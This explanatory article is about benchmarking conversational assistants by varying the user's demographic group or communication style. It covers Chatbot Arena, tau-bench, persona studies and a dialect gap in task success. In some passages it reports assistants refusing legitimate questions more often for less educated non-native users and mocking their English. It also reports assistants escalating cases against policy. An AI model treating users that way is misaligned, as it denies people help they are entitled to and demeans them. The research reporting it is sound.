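# Varying the user when evaluating conversational assistants: demographic groups or communication styles

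## How assistants are tested with real and simulated users

A conversational assistant is a computer program that people write or speak to in ordinary language. Nearly all current assistants run on a large language model, a system that has learned to continue conversations from a very large body of text. Companies, buyers and researchers compare assistants with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark for conversation also needs a user to talk with the assistant, and users may talk curtly or at length, in standard English or in a dialect. Most benchmarks are fixed-user evaluations, in which every assistant talks with the same user, or with users whose way of talking the evaluator doesn't deliberately vary. The score therefore can't show how the assistant would behave if a different person brought the same task.

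The three common set-ups are fixed questions, votes by real people, and conversations with a language model that plays the user. Each holds the user fixed in a different way.

### Fixed questions

The simplest test is a list of questions that each have one right answer. A script puts each question to the assistant and counts the correct answers. A well-known example is MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of test as the most common way to evaluate language models, partly because it is cheap and anyone can repeat it.

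The wording of the prompt is the only trace of a user in such a test, and it can change the score. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a harder successor to MMLU, compared 24 reasonable prompts. Scores on the original MMLU generally varied by 4 to 5% between prompts, and by 10.98% at most; on the new test they varied by about 2%, and by 3.74% at most. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) used 15 models' answers to questions in 100 wordings per subject, and showed how to separate the spread due to wording from the spread due to the choice of questions. These wordings were not chosen to reflect how particular kinds of users, such as hurried customers or customers from Glasgow, would phrase a question, so a difference in scores between two of them is not evidence about any kind of user.

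### Votes by real people

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, lets anyone ask anything. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The site had collected more than three million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

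To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(a voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model with a lead of 1 has about a 73% chance. The leaderboard ranks models by the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula has a term for each model but none for the voter, so votes from a retired nurse and a graduate student in machine learning count the same, and the result describes an average over the people who happened to vote.

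It is hard to know who actually voted. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations in their data were in English. The public log of votes can't be used to find out, because it identifies each voter only by a scrambled code derived from a network address and contains no text from the conversations, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The average voter also changed over time. For pairs of models that had not changed, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, although the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

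Arena's users vary enormously, but it still counts as a fixed-user evaluation here because nobody varies them on purpose or records how they differ. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that averaging over users and prompts hides variation specific to each. They propose a separate leaderboard for each prompt, which accounts for differences between prompts but not between users. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and had them compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

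### A language model as the customer

When an assistant has to complete a task over several turns, such as changing a flight, a fixed list of questions cannot adapt to its replies, and testing with volunteers is slow and expensive. Developers therefore use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the person talking to the assistant. The best-known benchmark of this type is *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which covers customer service, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

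Each task begins with a written instruction that only the simulated user receives. The revised version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), divides this instruction into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer does not know, and how to act. In one shop task, a customer named Ivan Hernandez wants to know when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order, provided the refund can go to a gift card. He knows his user ID and postcode but has forgotten his email address. The instruction ends with a direction to stay polite, brief and firm. Every simulated customer must also write one message at a time, give out information only as the assistant asks for it, invent nothing, and produce an end marker once the goal is met.

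The assistant never receives that instruction. It has the customer's messages, a written company policy, and tools for looking up and changing records in the shop's database. Under the policy, the assistant must establish who the customer is, may accept a return only if the order has arrived, and must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state that the task's author specified, and searches the assistant's messages for any information the customer was supposed to get. The attempt passes only if both are right, however charming the conversation was. Because a shop needs an assistant that works every time, Yao and colleagues also proposed pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an assistant handles a task correctly 80% of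 the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is only about one in six.

The simulated customer's wording can differ between those eight attempts because language models choose their words partly at random, but the instruction stays the same. Ivan Hernandez is always polite, brief and firm, and no version of the task has him ramble. Another task in the shop describes its customer as sad, in debt and very brief. The benchmark as a whole therefore includes some variety in manner, but each manner is paired with its own errand, so a low score on the sad customer's task might be due to the sadness or to the errand. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, removed such cues from the instructions before giving the shop tasks to real people.

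The format is still widely used. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, extended it to spoken conversations and large document collections in March 2026, and *T1-Bench* (2026) similarly pairs a simulated customer with a tool-using assistant. Barres and colleagues put the cost of one pass through all 279 of their tasks at about $40. Whether simulated customers behave enough like real ones is a serious question, but they make it easy to vary the user, because an evaluator can change one line of the instruction and leave everything else alone.

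### One refund, three customers

Suppose three customers have each bought the same kettle from the τ-bench shop, and none of the kettles heats up. The first customer writes: "Kettle broken. Refund to card." The second apologises for the bother, explains that the kettle was a birthday present for a parent, worries about having left it too late, mentions twice that money is tight, and eventually asks whether a refund is possible. The third writes in African American Vernacular English: "This kettle y'all sent me don't even heat up. I'm tryna get my money back on my card." This dialect has its own regular grammar, in which "don't" is the ordinary form with a singular subject like "kettle".

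All three customers want the same thing and the policy treats them alike, so the correct final state of the database is the same for each. The conversations could still go differently. The first customer has given neither a name nor an order number, so the assistant has to ask for both. It might comfort the second with a promise that the policy does not allow. It might misread a phrase from the third, or respond to what it has guessed about the speaker. τ-bench would detect these problems only if the refund went wrong or required information was missing. It would count the same refund as an equal success even if one customer needed twice as many messages to get it.

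An evaluator can change four things about a customer: what the customer wants (such as an exchange instead of a refund), what the customer knows (such as the order number), how the customer talks, and who the customer is (such as age, education or country). Changing what customers want or know usually changes the task, and often the right answer too. The two approaches to testing user differences try to hold wants and knowledge constant, and differ mainly in how they treat the other two.

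A sociodemographic design varies users by social group. For example, Seshadri and colleagues recruited speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English, along with people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and drew everyone's tasks from the same pool. A communication-style design varies how users talk, regardless of their social group. The evaluator can take the styles from an established questionnaire such as the Communication Styles Inventory (CSI), which describes a person's way of communicating on six dimensions. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated users on six CSI traits. The first two kettle customers are examples of the communication-style design, and the third is an example of the sociodemographic design. Dialect is a borderline case, since it is a way of talking, but it counts as sociodemographic here because listeners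 take it as a sign of where a person comes from.

Studies with simulated users vary demographic group or communication style through a persona, a written description that the simulated user is told to enact. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a list of demographic, stylistic or interest attributes, and contrasts it with a default user about whom the prompt discloses nothing distinctive. A demographic cue is a sign of group membership that the assistant can see, such as a name, a stated age or a dialect. A persona may not produce any such cue. If it describes a woman of 64 who never mentions her age and writes like anyone else, the assistant has nothing to react to. Cues can also come from sources other than the simulated user. In a telecom task published by Barres and colleagues, the company's records list the customer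 as born in 1985. If the simulated user on that account were told to be 64, the assistant could receive two different ages for the same person.

### Factors, cells and confounding

The remaining terms come from the statistics of experiments, and the kettle will do for them too. A factor is anything that the evaluator varies deliberately. Take two, talkativeness and anxiety, with two levels each. Combining them gives four kinds of customer, and each combination is a cell. An experiment that tests combinations of several factors, so as to separate the effect of each from the others, has a factorial design. Here are invented results for one assistant, as successful refunds out of 100 attempts in each cell:

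| | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 80 | 76 |
| Talkative | 74 | 50 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the score when that factor changes. Going from terse to talkative reduces the number of refunds by 6 among calm customers and by 26 among anxious ones, so the main effect of talkativeness is a reduction of 16. That average describes neither group well because the effect of talkativeness depends on whether the customer is anxious, which is called an interaction.

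A second assistant might score 70 in every cell, which is also the first assistant's average. An evaluator who tested both with only the terse, calm customer would find the first assistant better by 10 refunds, while one who used only the talkative, anxious customer would find it worse by 20. This is a user-by-assistant interaction, meaning that the difference between users is larger for some assistants than for others. When there is such an interaction, the ranking may depend on which user the benchmark's author happened to write.

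Two factors are confounded when they change together, so their effects can't be told apart. One of the first two kettle customers is terse and calm and the other is talkative and anxious, so the gap of 30 between their cells could come from the talkativeness, the anxiety or the combination. Finding out which requires results from the two missing cells, a terse, anxious customer and a talkative, calm one.

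Published benchmarks do this as well. Barres and colleagues wrote an "Easy" and a "Hard" persona for their telecom tasks. The Easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is friendly and patient and has average technical skills. The Hard persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who knows little about phones, gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and volunteers no information. Assistants tended to do better with the Easy persona, but the two differ in age, occupation, knowledge and temperament, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Each task was also randomly assigned only one persona or none, and with 114 tasks split three ways, some of the gap may be due to chance differences between the sets of tasks. Chance could also have affected the more surprising finding that assistants did no better, and sometimes worse, with no persona than with the Hard one.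 If this finding holds up, a simulated user without a persona can't be treated as a neutral customer.

Testing with real users introduces confounding. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues chose their own topics, so older and younger voters may have disagreed about the models partly because they asked for different things. Giving everyone the same task, such as returning a kettle, would remove that explanation, but it would not separate the effects of age from those of the speech habits that go with it.

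## Deciding whether one fixed user is enough

An evaluator has to run all the tasks again for each added kind of user, so a benchmark with six kinds of user needs about six times as many conversations as one with a single fixed user. Whether the extra conversations are worth the money depends largely on whether changing the user shifts every assistant's score by the same amount.

### What goes into a score

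Each score in a conversational benchmark comes from one assistant doing one task for one user. Statisticians write such a score as a sum:

score = overall mean + assistant + task + user + assistant×task + assistant×user + task×user + assistant×task×user + noise

The overall mean is the average score across everything the evaluator ran. The next three terms are main effects, measured here from that mean, so the user term is how far one user's conversations score above or below it. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. The assistant×user term is how much higher or lower an assistant scores with a particular user than its general ability and that user's general difficulty would predict. Noise is the variation in score when the same assistant repeats the same task for the same user.

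Suppose two assistants do the same tasks for the same user, and the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The overall mean, the task and user effects, and the task×user interaction cancel because they are the same in both scores. If every assistant completes 10 fewer refunds per 100 with the anxious kettle customer, the ranking doesn't change. The assistant×user term doesn't cancel, because it differs between assistants. When it favours the weaker assistant by more than the difference in general ability, the weaker assistant scores higher.

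A pure user effect can still matter. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, separates the components of a score that change the ranking from those that move all scores up or down together. It counts the second kind as errors only when the absolute level matters. A shop choosing between two assistants can ignore the 10 lost refunds, but they matter to a shop that has promised a 90% success rate.

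Adding tasks does not remove the assistant×user term. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked through the same problem for benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. Judges disagree about which systems are better, and with only one judge that disagreement stays in the result however many questions the benchmark contains. The algebra is the same if a user takes the judge's place. With one user, drawn at random from the users of interest, and unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking can rise no higher than

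V(assistant) / (V(assistant) + V(assistant×user))

Here V is the variance of a term, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects general differences between assistants. If those differences have a standard deviation of 5 points and the interaction has a standard deviation of 3, reliability with one user is at most 25/34, or 0.74. With four users, the maximum rises to 0.92. If the assistants differ more, with a standard deviation of 15, the maximum with one user is already 0.96.

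For MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, Anand put the ceiling at 0.798 when one current judge awarded points, just short of the conventional 0.8. It rose to 0.986 when judges chose between two answers instead. A fixed-user evaluation can't measure the size of the assistant×user term, because that requires at least two users.

### Two assistants and three kinds of user

Here are invented scores for two assistants, each tested on the same tasks with three kinds of user:

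| | First user | Second user | Third user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Assistant B | 92 | 80 | 62 | 78 |
| Average | 86 | 80 | 71 | 79 |

An evaluator who tests only the first user would pick B, which leads by 12 points, but averaging the scores from all three users puts A ahead by 2. The evaluator couldn't tell from B's 92 with the first user or its average of 78 that it scores 62 with the third.

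In the sum, A's general ability is 1 point above the overall mean and B's is 1 point below. The users' main effects are +7, +1 and −8. The interaction adds 7 points to B's score with the first user and 1 with the second, and subtracts 8 with the third. A's score changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The interaction is several times larger than the difference in general ability, so whether A or B scores higher depends on the choice of user.

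The bottom row of the table would be the same if A had scored 87, 81 and 72, and B 85, 79 and 70. A would then lead by 2 points with every user, and any one of the three users would have been enough to rank A and B. Readers of a benchmark that publishes only the average score for each kind of user therefore can't tell whether the ranking depends on the user.

The average also depends on how common each kind of user is. B has the higher average when the first kind is more than one and a half times as common as the third. If 60% of a shop's customers are of the first kind and 20% are of the third, B averages 83.6. The shop might reasonably choose B, but a fifth of its customers would get an assistant that scores only 62 with their kind of user.

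### The same tasks with different personas

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment with 20 language models in *PersonaChatBench*. They assembled 806 tasks in health consultation, coding, mathematics tutoring, financial advice, customer service and travel planning, and paired each task with several simulated users, each with a persona that the assistant never sees. In the health tasks, for example, a patient with the same medical history might be an informed person who volunteers details or a private, hurried novice. A neutral user with the same facts but no persona is the baseline.

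In five of the six domains, all users for a given task start with the same opening message and the same saved first reply from the assistant, so any difference must arise later in the conversation. In mathematics, each simulated student writes their own opening, so the comparison also includes differences in the first exchange.

Deng and colleagues score the task and the user's needs separately. For programming tasks, hidden tests check the program. In customer-service cases, the assistant must make the right decision, do the required look-ups and end the case as company policy prescribes. The needs score covers wishes in the persona, such as plain language or a check of the order record. A judge, usually the model GPT-6 Luna, awards 1, ½ or 0 for each wish, but only if the simulated user has voiced it and the assistant has had a chance to respond.

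The table gives the gap in task score between the best-served and worst-served users, averaged over the 20 models. It leaves out travel, where the task score requires the assistant to record a choice even if the traveller wants to put it off.

| Domain | Tasks | Gap between users, in points | Planned conversations per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 200 | 7.02 | 1,200 |
| Coding | 100 | 8.14 | 700 |
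| Mathematics | 205 | 1.57 | 1,435 |
| Finance | 97 | 3.09 | 1,164 |
| Customer service | 132 | 8.98 | 1,452 |

These gaps are averages over all the models, so they measure the effect of the user but don't show whether the ranking changes, as with the bottom row of the A and B table. In the health comparison, all 20 assistants covered less of the necessary questioning with the private novice than with the informed patient, seemingly mainly because the novice revealed fewer facts. The size of the gap varied between assistants. Testing with only a cooperative patient would have given every assistant a flattering score.

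In customer service, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra completed 94.70% of cases with customers who doubt their own facts and 71.97% with customers who want to know the reason for a decision. This is the largest gap among 560 possible comparisons (28 pairs of personas for each of 20 models), so it doesn't show how large a typical gap is, but it has a plausible explanation. After the assistant has approved a request, the reason-seeking customer asks why the problem arose. Many assistants can't find a cause and pass the customer to a manager, although the policy requires them to close the case. In the 14 models that Deng and colleagues analysed in detail, this happened in 31.2% of approved cases with reason-seekers and 3.8% with neutral customers.

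Some models fall into this trap much more often than others, and the ranking changes as a result. These are the percentages of cases completed by four of the 20 models, rounded:

| | Neutral customer | Customer who wants the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93 | 80 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88 | 72 |
| Kimi K3 | 74 | 76 |

Sonnet leads Grok by 6 points with neutral customers but trails it by 4 with reason-seekers. Astra likewise goes from 14 points ahead of Kimi to 4 behind. Each model's change is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so either deficit could be due to chance. But Astra's score fell 16 points while Kimi's rose 2, and that difference is hard to attribute to chance, even though the pair was picked as an extreme case. An evaluator who tested only neutral customers would have had no reason to doubt Astra's lead.

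Some differences appear in the needs score but not in the task score. Self-doubting customers had the highest average task score of any customer-service persona, 78.71, and the lowest needs score, 37.13. The assistants processed their requests but seldom looked up the fact the customer was unsure about. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on tasks and fifth on needs, while GPT-6 Astra ranked third on tasks and first on needs. The needs rankings deserve some caution because Astra's coding figure is based on 24 of 600 planned conversations, and the judge belongs to the same model family as the four leaders.

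The benchmark's main limitation is that most of its personas combine several traits, so a gap between them can't be traced to any one trait. The private novice, for example, knows little medicine, volunteers little, guards sensitive information and is short of time. The customer-service personas are an exception, because each changes only one trait. The size of the gaps is also unrepresentative. For finance, Deng and colleagues started with 361 questions and kept 97 on which earlier runs had given different clients clearly different results. They chose the coding tasks and customer-service personas with a similar aim. The gaps therefore show what can happen when users can influence the outcome, and average gaps on ordinary tasks are probably smaller.

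Losses were larger in a related benchmark of agents that operate a web browser. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 74 tasks, first with the original written instructions and then with requests that simulated users had rephrased in character. Average completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score, so most of the drop is an effect of the user, but the ranking changed too. With requests from older users, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from second place to seventh and Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first. However, the rephrased requests sometimes left out or added a requirement, so what the users wanted changed along with how they talked. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to.

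### Do individual people rank assistants differently?

Simulated users may exaggerate the differences between real people. Chatbot Arena's votes can be used to check this, because some visitors vote often enough to have a ranking of their own. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 people with at least 25 votes, and compared the results with the ranking from everyone's votes. They did this once with the Bradley–Terry model and once with Elo ratings, which move points from the losing model to the winning one after every vote.

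With Elo ratings, the average correlation between a voter's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With Bradley–Terry, the average was 0.04, and 57% of voters had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is misleading for most individuals.

The study has too few votes per person to support that conclusion. The average voter wrote 59 prompts, which gives each of the 20 models about six appearances, and a voter with 25 prompts has only two or three per model. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely between voters even if everyone had the same tastes. The Bradley–Terry method is affected most because it has no finite estimate for a model that has won all of its few contests, which may be why the same votes yield such different correlations. Simulating 115 voters who all share the average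 taste would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone, but the study reports no such comparison. It does report that a voter's topics and writing style help to predict their ratings. This is better evidence of real differences, although the study tested it on only 18 people and used the same 18 to choose the prediction model's settings.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 Arena votes to estimate how widely tastes vary across the population, instead of ranking individuals from a handful of votes. These tastes included how much people value accuracy, length, tables or links. They then simulated users with those tastes and estimated which of ten models would suit each one best. For 53% of the simulated users, the best model was not the one that suits the average user.

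The gain from acting on this was modest. If every simulated user got their own best model, they would prefer its answer to that of the average favourite 55% of the time. That figure counts users who keep the average favourite as an even split, and it rises to roughly 59% among those who switch. A leaderboard's top model can therefore be the "wrong" one for half the leaderboard's readers, but most of them lose little because the leading models are closely matched. These figures may overstate the differences between people, because Fradkin and colleagues can't separate lasting tastes from changes in what the same person wants from one vote to the next.

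### Users with a history

A benchmark's fixed user usually has no history, because the evaluator sends each question in a stateless call, where the model has no record of earlier conversations. Many real users are logged in to a product that remembers things about them. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in repeated stateless calls.

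Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and on all nine the logged-in answers varied more than the stateless ones. For example, the stateless model named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% when asked to recommend companies, compared with 35% and 37% in the users' own accounts. The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two of them from MMLU, and on the MMLU questions the logged-in answers also varied more. The researchers chose questions on which even the stateless answers varied, so the result doesn't apply to questions with an obvious answer. The chat products may also add their own instructions and settings, which would mix the effect of the product with that of the user's history.

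Wang and colleagues then ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, giving the model either someone's earlier conversations or a short description of the person. The variation in one model's score between users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. They conclude that personalization could completely reorder the ranking, but that would follow only if the same history changed different models' scores by different amounts. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any stateless run, while GPT-4o mini's scores with and without simulated users overlapped, which hints at such a difference. But two models, both now old, are too few to establish it. For an assistant with a memory, it is safest to treat a stateless score as the score for a first-time user.

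### The case for keeping the user fixed

A fixed user makes results easy to compare. An evaluator can compare next year's assistant with this year's only if the user stays the same, and one user is easier to preserve than eight. The user can also vary within a single study. In the finance tasks of PersonaChatBench, the clients of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 were played by a different model from the one used for the other assistants, so Deng and colleagues had to leave both out of their main comparison.

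Using one fixed user is also much cheaper. The five domains in the table above contain 734 tasks and require 5,951 conversations per assistant, about eight times as many as one conversation per task. With a fixed budget, the evaluator would have to cut tasks or repetitions to add users.

Simulated users make more mistakes when they have a complicated persona to play. In customer service, the simulator audit rejected 14.4% of conversations with the customer who bundles several questions together, compared with 0.5% of those with the neutral customer. If the evaluator doesn't catch these mistakes, they affect the score as if the assistant had caused them.

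In some domains, varying the user may reveal little. The gap in mathematics is only 1.57 points, and a tutor's final solution is right or wrong regardless of who asked for it. The gap is small partly because the tutors solved 99% of the easiest problems across all students, which left almost no room for a difference. On 29 harder proof problems, GPT-5.5 scored 86.21 with one student persona and 68.97 with another. This gap was again selected for its size, and it amounts to five proofs.

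Even when the choice of user affects results, one fixed user can be enough to rank assistants that differ widely. In customer service, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and MiniMax M3 last with both neutral customers and reason-seekers. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.9. Most changes in rank were among models that scored within a few points of each other.

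### When more users are worth paying for

The size of the gap between the assistants is therefore a good first indication of whether one fixed user is enough. No user effect seen so far would overturn a 40-point lead, but the customer-service figures show that a single change in the user's manner can eliminate a 5-point lead.

Scores are likely to differ between users when the assistant has to draw information out of the user, as in a medical consultation, or when success depends on how the conversation ends. They are less likely to differ when the first message contains everything the assistant needs and a program can check the answer. If the assistants already score near 100, the evaluator needs harder tasks or a second measure, such as the needs score, before adding users will show much.

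Sometimes the purpose of the evaluation determines whether one fixed user is enough. A public service that has to work for speakers of every dialect needs to know its lowest score across dialects, which a ranking based on one user can't provide, even if the ranking is correct. The same goes for a company that already gets more complaints from one group of customers than from others. But a developer who wants to know whether last night's update broke the refund tool can repeat the test with the usual customer.

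If none of this settles the question, a pilot is affordable. Testing three leading assistants with three very different users on 132 tasks takes 1,188 conversations, which would cost about $170 at the rate Barres and colleagues reported for their benchmark. The evaluator should look at the differences between assistants under each user, since a drop that all three share doesn't affect the choice. Each comparison will be uncertain by several points, so a pilot of this size can reveal a reversal like Astra's but can't rule out a small one. If the differences between assistants hardly change from user to user, one user is enough for the ranking, and the evaluator can spend the rest of the budget on more tasks.

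## Comparing how assistants serve demographic groups

The most familiar way to choose which kinds of user to test is by social group. To measure how an assistant's performance differs between groups, an evaluator can either recruit people from each group and give everyone the same tasks, or send the assistant one fixed request and change only a demographic cue, such as the user's name.

A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who each ask the τ-bench shop, in their own words, for a refund on a broken kettle may differ in what they mention first, how they respond when the assistant asks for an order number, and how soon they give up. A gap in completed refunds between many such customers reflects all these differences, so it measures how well the assistant serves each group as its members actually behave. In a cue test, the assistant receives the same message, "Kettle broken. Refund to card.", from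 an account in the name of Emily and from one in the name of Lakisha, so any difference beyond chance is a reaction to the name. An assistant could pass this test even if it often misunderstands one group's everyday speech.

### Real customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people to play the customer in τ-bench's shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they first ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer. They then picked 18, three from each of six difficulty levels ranging from never completed to always completed. Each participant did two harder and two easier tasks by typing to a GPT-4o assistant. Written instructions specified what the customer wanted and knew, and asked participants to otherwise talk as they normally would.

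The American participants fell into three age bands and were either White people who said they mostly speak Standard American English (SAE) or Black people who said they mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except that the researchers found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 and over.

| Group | Age | Tasks completed (%) | Right action, wrong details (%) | Calibration error |
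|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 18–34 | 49.2 | 27.9 | 13.0 |
| SAE | 35–54 | 52.2 | 24.5 | 11.3 |
| SAE | 55+ | 52.1 | 23.2 | 14.5 |
| AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 18.9 |
| AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9 | 37.8 | 21.6 |
| AAVE | 55+ | 33.4 | 45.8 | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 33.3 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 38.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 33.8 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for SAE speakers and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and still found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers.

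Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that the disparity grows with age, but the evidence is weaker. They fitted a separate model to each age band, which doesn't test whether the gaps differ. If we treat every conversation as independent, the gap is 19 ± 13 points in the oldest band and 8 ± 11 points in the youngest, so the apparent growth could be due to chance.

Differences between countries were not statistically significant. But with about 160 conversations per country, the margin of error when comparing two countries is about 11 points, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 5 or 8 points. In Nigeria, the researchers also had to recruit participants through other participants, so those in the sample may resemble each other more than Nigerians in general do.

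Much of the dialect gap came from conversations in which the assistant took the right kind of action but got the details wrong, for example by exchanging a keyboard for the wrong model. This happened in 25.2% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.0% with AAVE speakers. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations with real people, they attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user alone and 24.5% to the assistant alone, but they don't break these figures down by group. Some of the gap could therefore come from how participants read or followed the written instructions, rather than from the assistant misreading the dialect. Customers asking for help with their own problems wouldn't have such instructions to follow.

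Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench, and so could not have learned the tasks in training. Current assistants are several generations newer and may have a smaller gap, or none. The study also tested only one assistant, so it can't show a buyer comparing products whether another would have served AAVE speakers better.

### How well simulated customers predicted each group

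Seshadri and colleagues also asked whether simulated customers would have predicted these results. Their measure, the calibration error, is the average distance between the success rate with real people and the rate with simulated ones:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here i indexes the six difficulty levels, hᵢ is the success rate with real people at that level, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the level's share of the human conversations. American participants completed 30.8% of the tasks that simulated customers always failed, a distance of 30.8 points. They completed 39.0% of the tasks that simulated customers completed 60% of the time, a distance of 21 points. The average over all six levels was 15.1 points.

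Some of this error would appear even if simulated customers were perfect substitutes, because the same five runs determined both the tasks' levels and the predictions. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, and its prediction is then 0. This problem affects every group, so it doesn't explain why the error was 11.7 for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

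The main reason is that every group was compared with the same simulated customers, whose average success rate was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. SAE speakers averaged almost exactly that, so the error for them consists of overestimates at some levels and underestimates at others. AAVE speakers averaged about 11 points less, so the error for them could hardly have been below 11 points even if the simulated customers had matched the pattern across levels.

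The simulated customers also used phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for human participants, and asked questions about twice as often. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. Excess politeness is a poor explanation for the difference between the dialects, because SAE and AAVE speakers were about equally polite. The new instruction also lowered the simulated success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, closer to the AAVE average, which by itself would have reduced the error for AAVE speakers.

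An evaluator who uses simulated customers can predict an assistant's average performance well and still miss a demographic group that the assistant serves much worse.

### Telling the assistant who is asking

Cue tests are much cheaper than recruitment because people don't have to take part in the conversations. An early example, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Some tested common misconceptions and the rest came from science exams. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country.

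On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. They did worst for users who were both. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% without a biography, and it mocked the user's English in some of those refusals. Among highly educated users, the user's country made little difference to how GPT-4 or Llama performed, but Claude did worse for the Iranian users.

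These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are obsolete and few people describe their lives before asking a science question. Language models also wrote most of the biographies for the education and English tests, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that these are caricatures that may have exaggerated the effects. A model that adapts its answers to a caricature of a villager may treat a real person with little schooling quite differently.

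A name is a more natural cue, because some products store it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested six OpenAI models. They took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They used only the first message because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. Another language model then compared the replies for quality and for harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Since a tested model might suggest nursing to John on another attempt, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

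The study found no significant difference in quality by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to a random sample of English messages, but the rate was above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories. The results for race are less certain because the grading model agreed less closely with human raters about racial stereotypes than about gender ones.

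OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 prompts that OpenAI chose because an earlier model gave biased answers to them. The user opens with something like "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian" and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. This version compares only male and female names and checks only for harmful stereotypes, so a good result isn't evidence that the model helps older customers or dialect speakers equally well. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the 2024 study, acknowledges that many users never share a name and that other information about them probably matters too.

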